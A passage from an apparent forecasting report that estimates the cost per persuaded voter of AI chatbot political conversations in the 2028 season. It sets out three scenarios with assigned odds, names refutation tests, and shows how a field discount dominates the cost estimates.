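| Willing talkers | 0 to 50% higher | 2 to 4 times as high | 5 to 7.5 | $12–$57 | $86–$410 |

In the *scarce attention* scenario, models improve but their effects fade as before, and voters tire of political messages from machines. This scenario would be wrong if a campaign in the 2028 season got several hundred unpaid conversations for under $3 each.

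In the *stronger persuasion* scenario, newer models continue to make gains in persuasion on the day of the conversation, and those gains last. Support for in-state tuition rose by about 13 percentage points in the first immigration experiment and 20.3 in the repeat eight months later, so a 50% increase over three years is plausible. A five-week follow-up of the leading models would refute this scenario if the whole 95% interval were below 7.5 points. If the true effect were still 5 points, a trial with about 6,300 people per group would have an 80% chance of refuting it.

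In the *willing talkers* scenario, people have become so used to chatbots that many more accept an invitation to discuss politics with one. In Chen and colleagues' unpaid test, 0.38% of the people reached typed something. If the figure in 2028 is clearly below twice that share, 0.76%, the scenario has not come true.

Reasonable odds might be 50% for scarce attention, 20% for stronger persuasion, 10% for willing talkers, and 20% for mixtures and surprises. Scarce attention gets the highest odds because it requires the least change, and because past forecasts overestimated how often people would encounter AI persuasion. Stronger persuasion would get higher odds if anyone had shown that the newer models' larger effects last longer than a day.

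The field discount, applied in the last column of the table, affects the forecast more than the choice of scenario does. A discount of 14% multiplies every cost by seven, while the lowest and highest costs in the stronger persuasion scenario differ only by a factor of two. A trial like the one described in the previous section, with about 1,600 people per group who had answered a real advertisement, would narrow this forecast more than another two years of data on inference prices.
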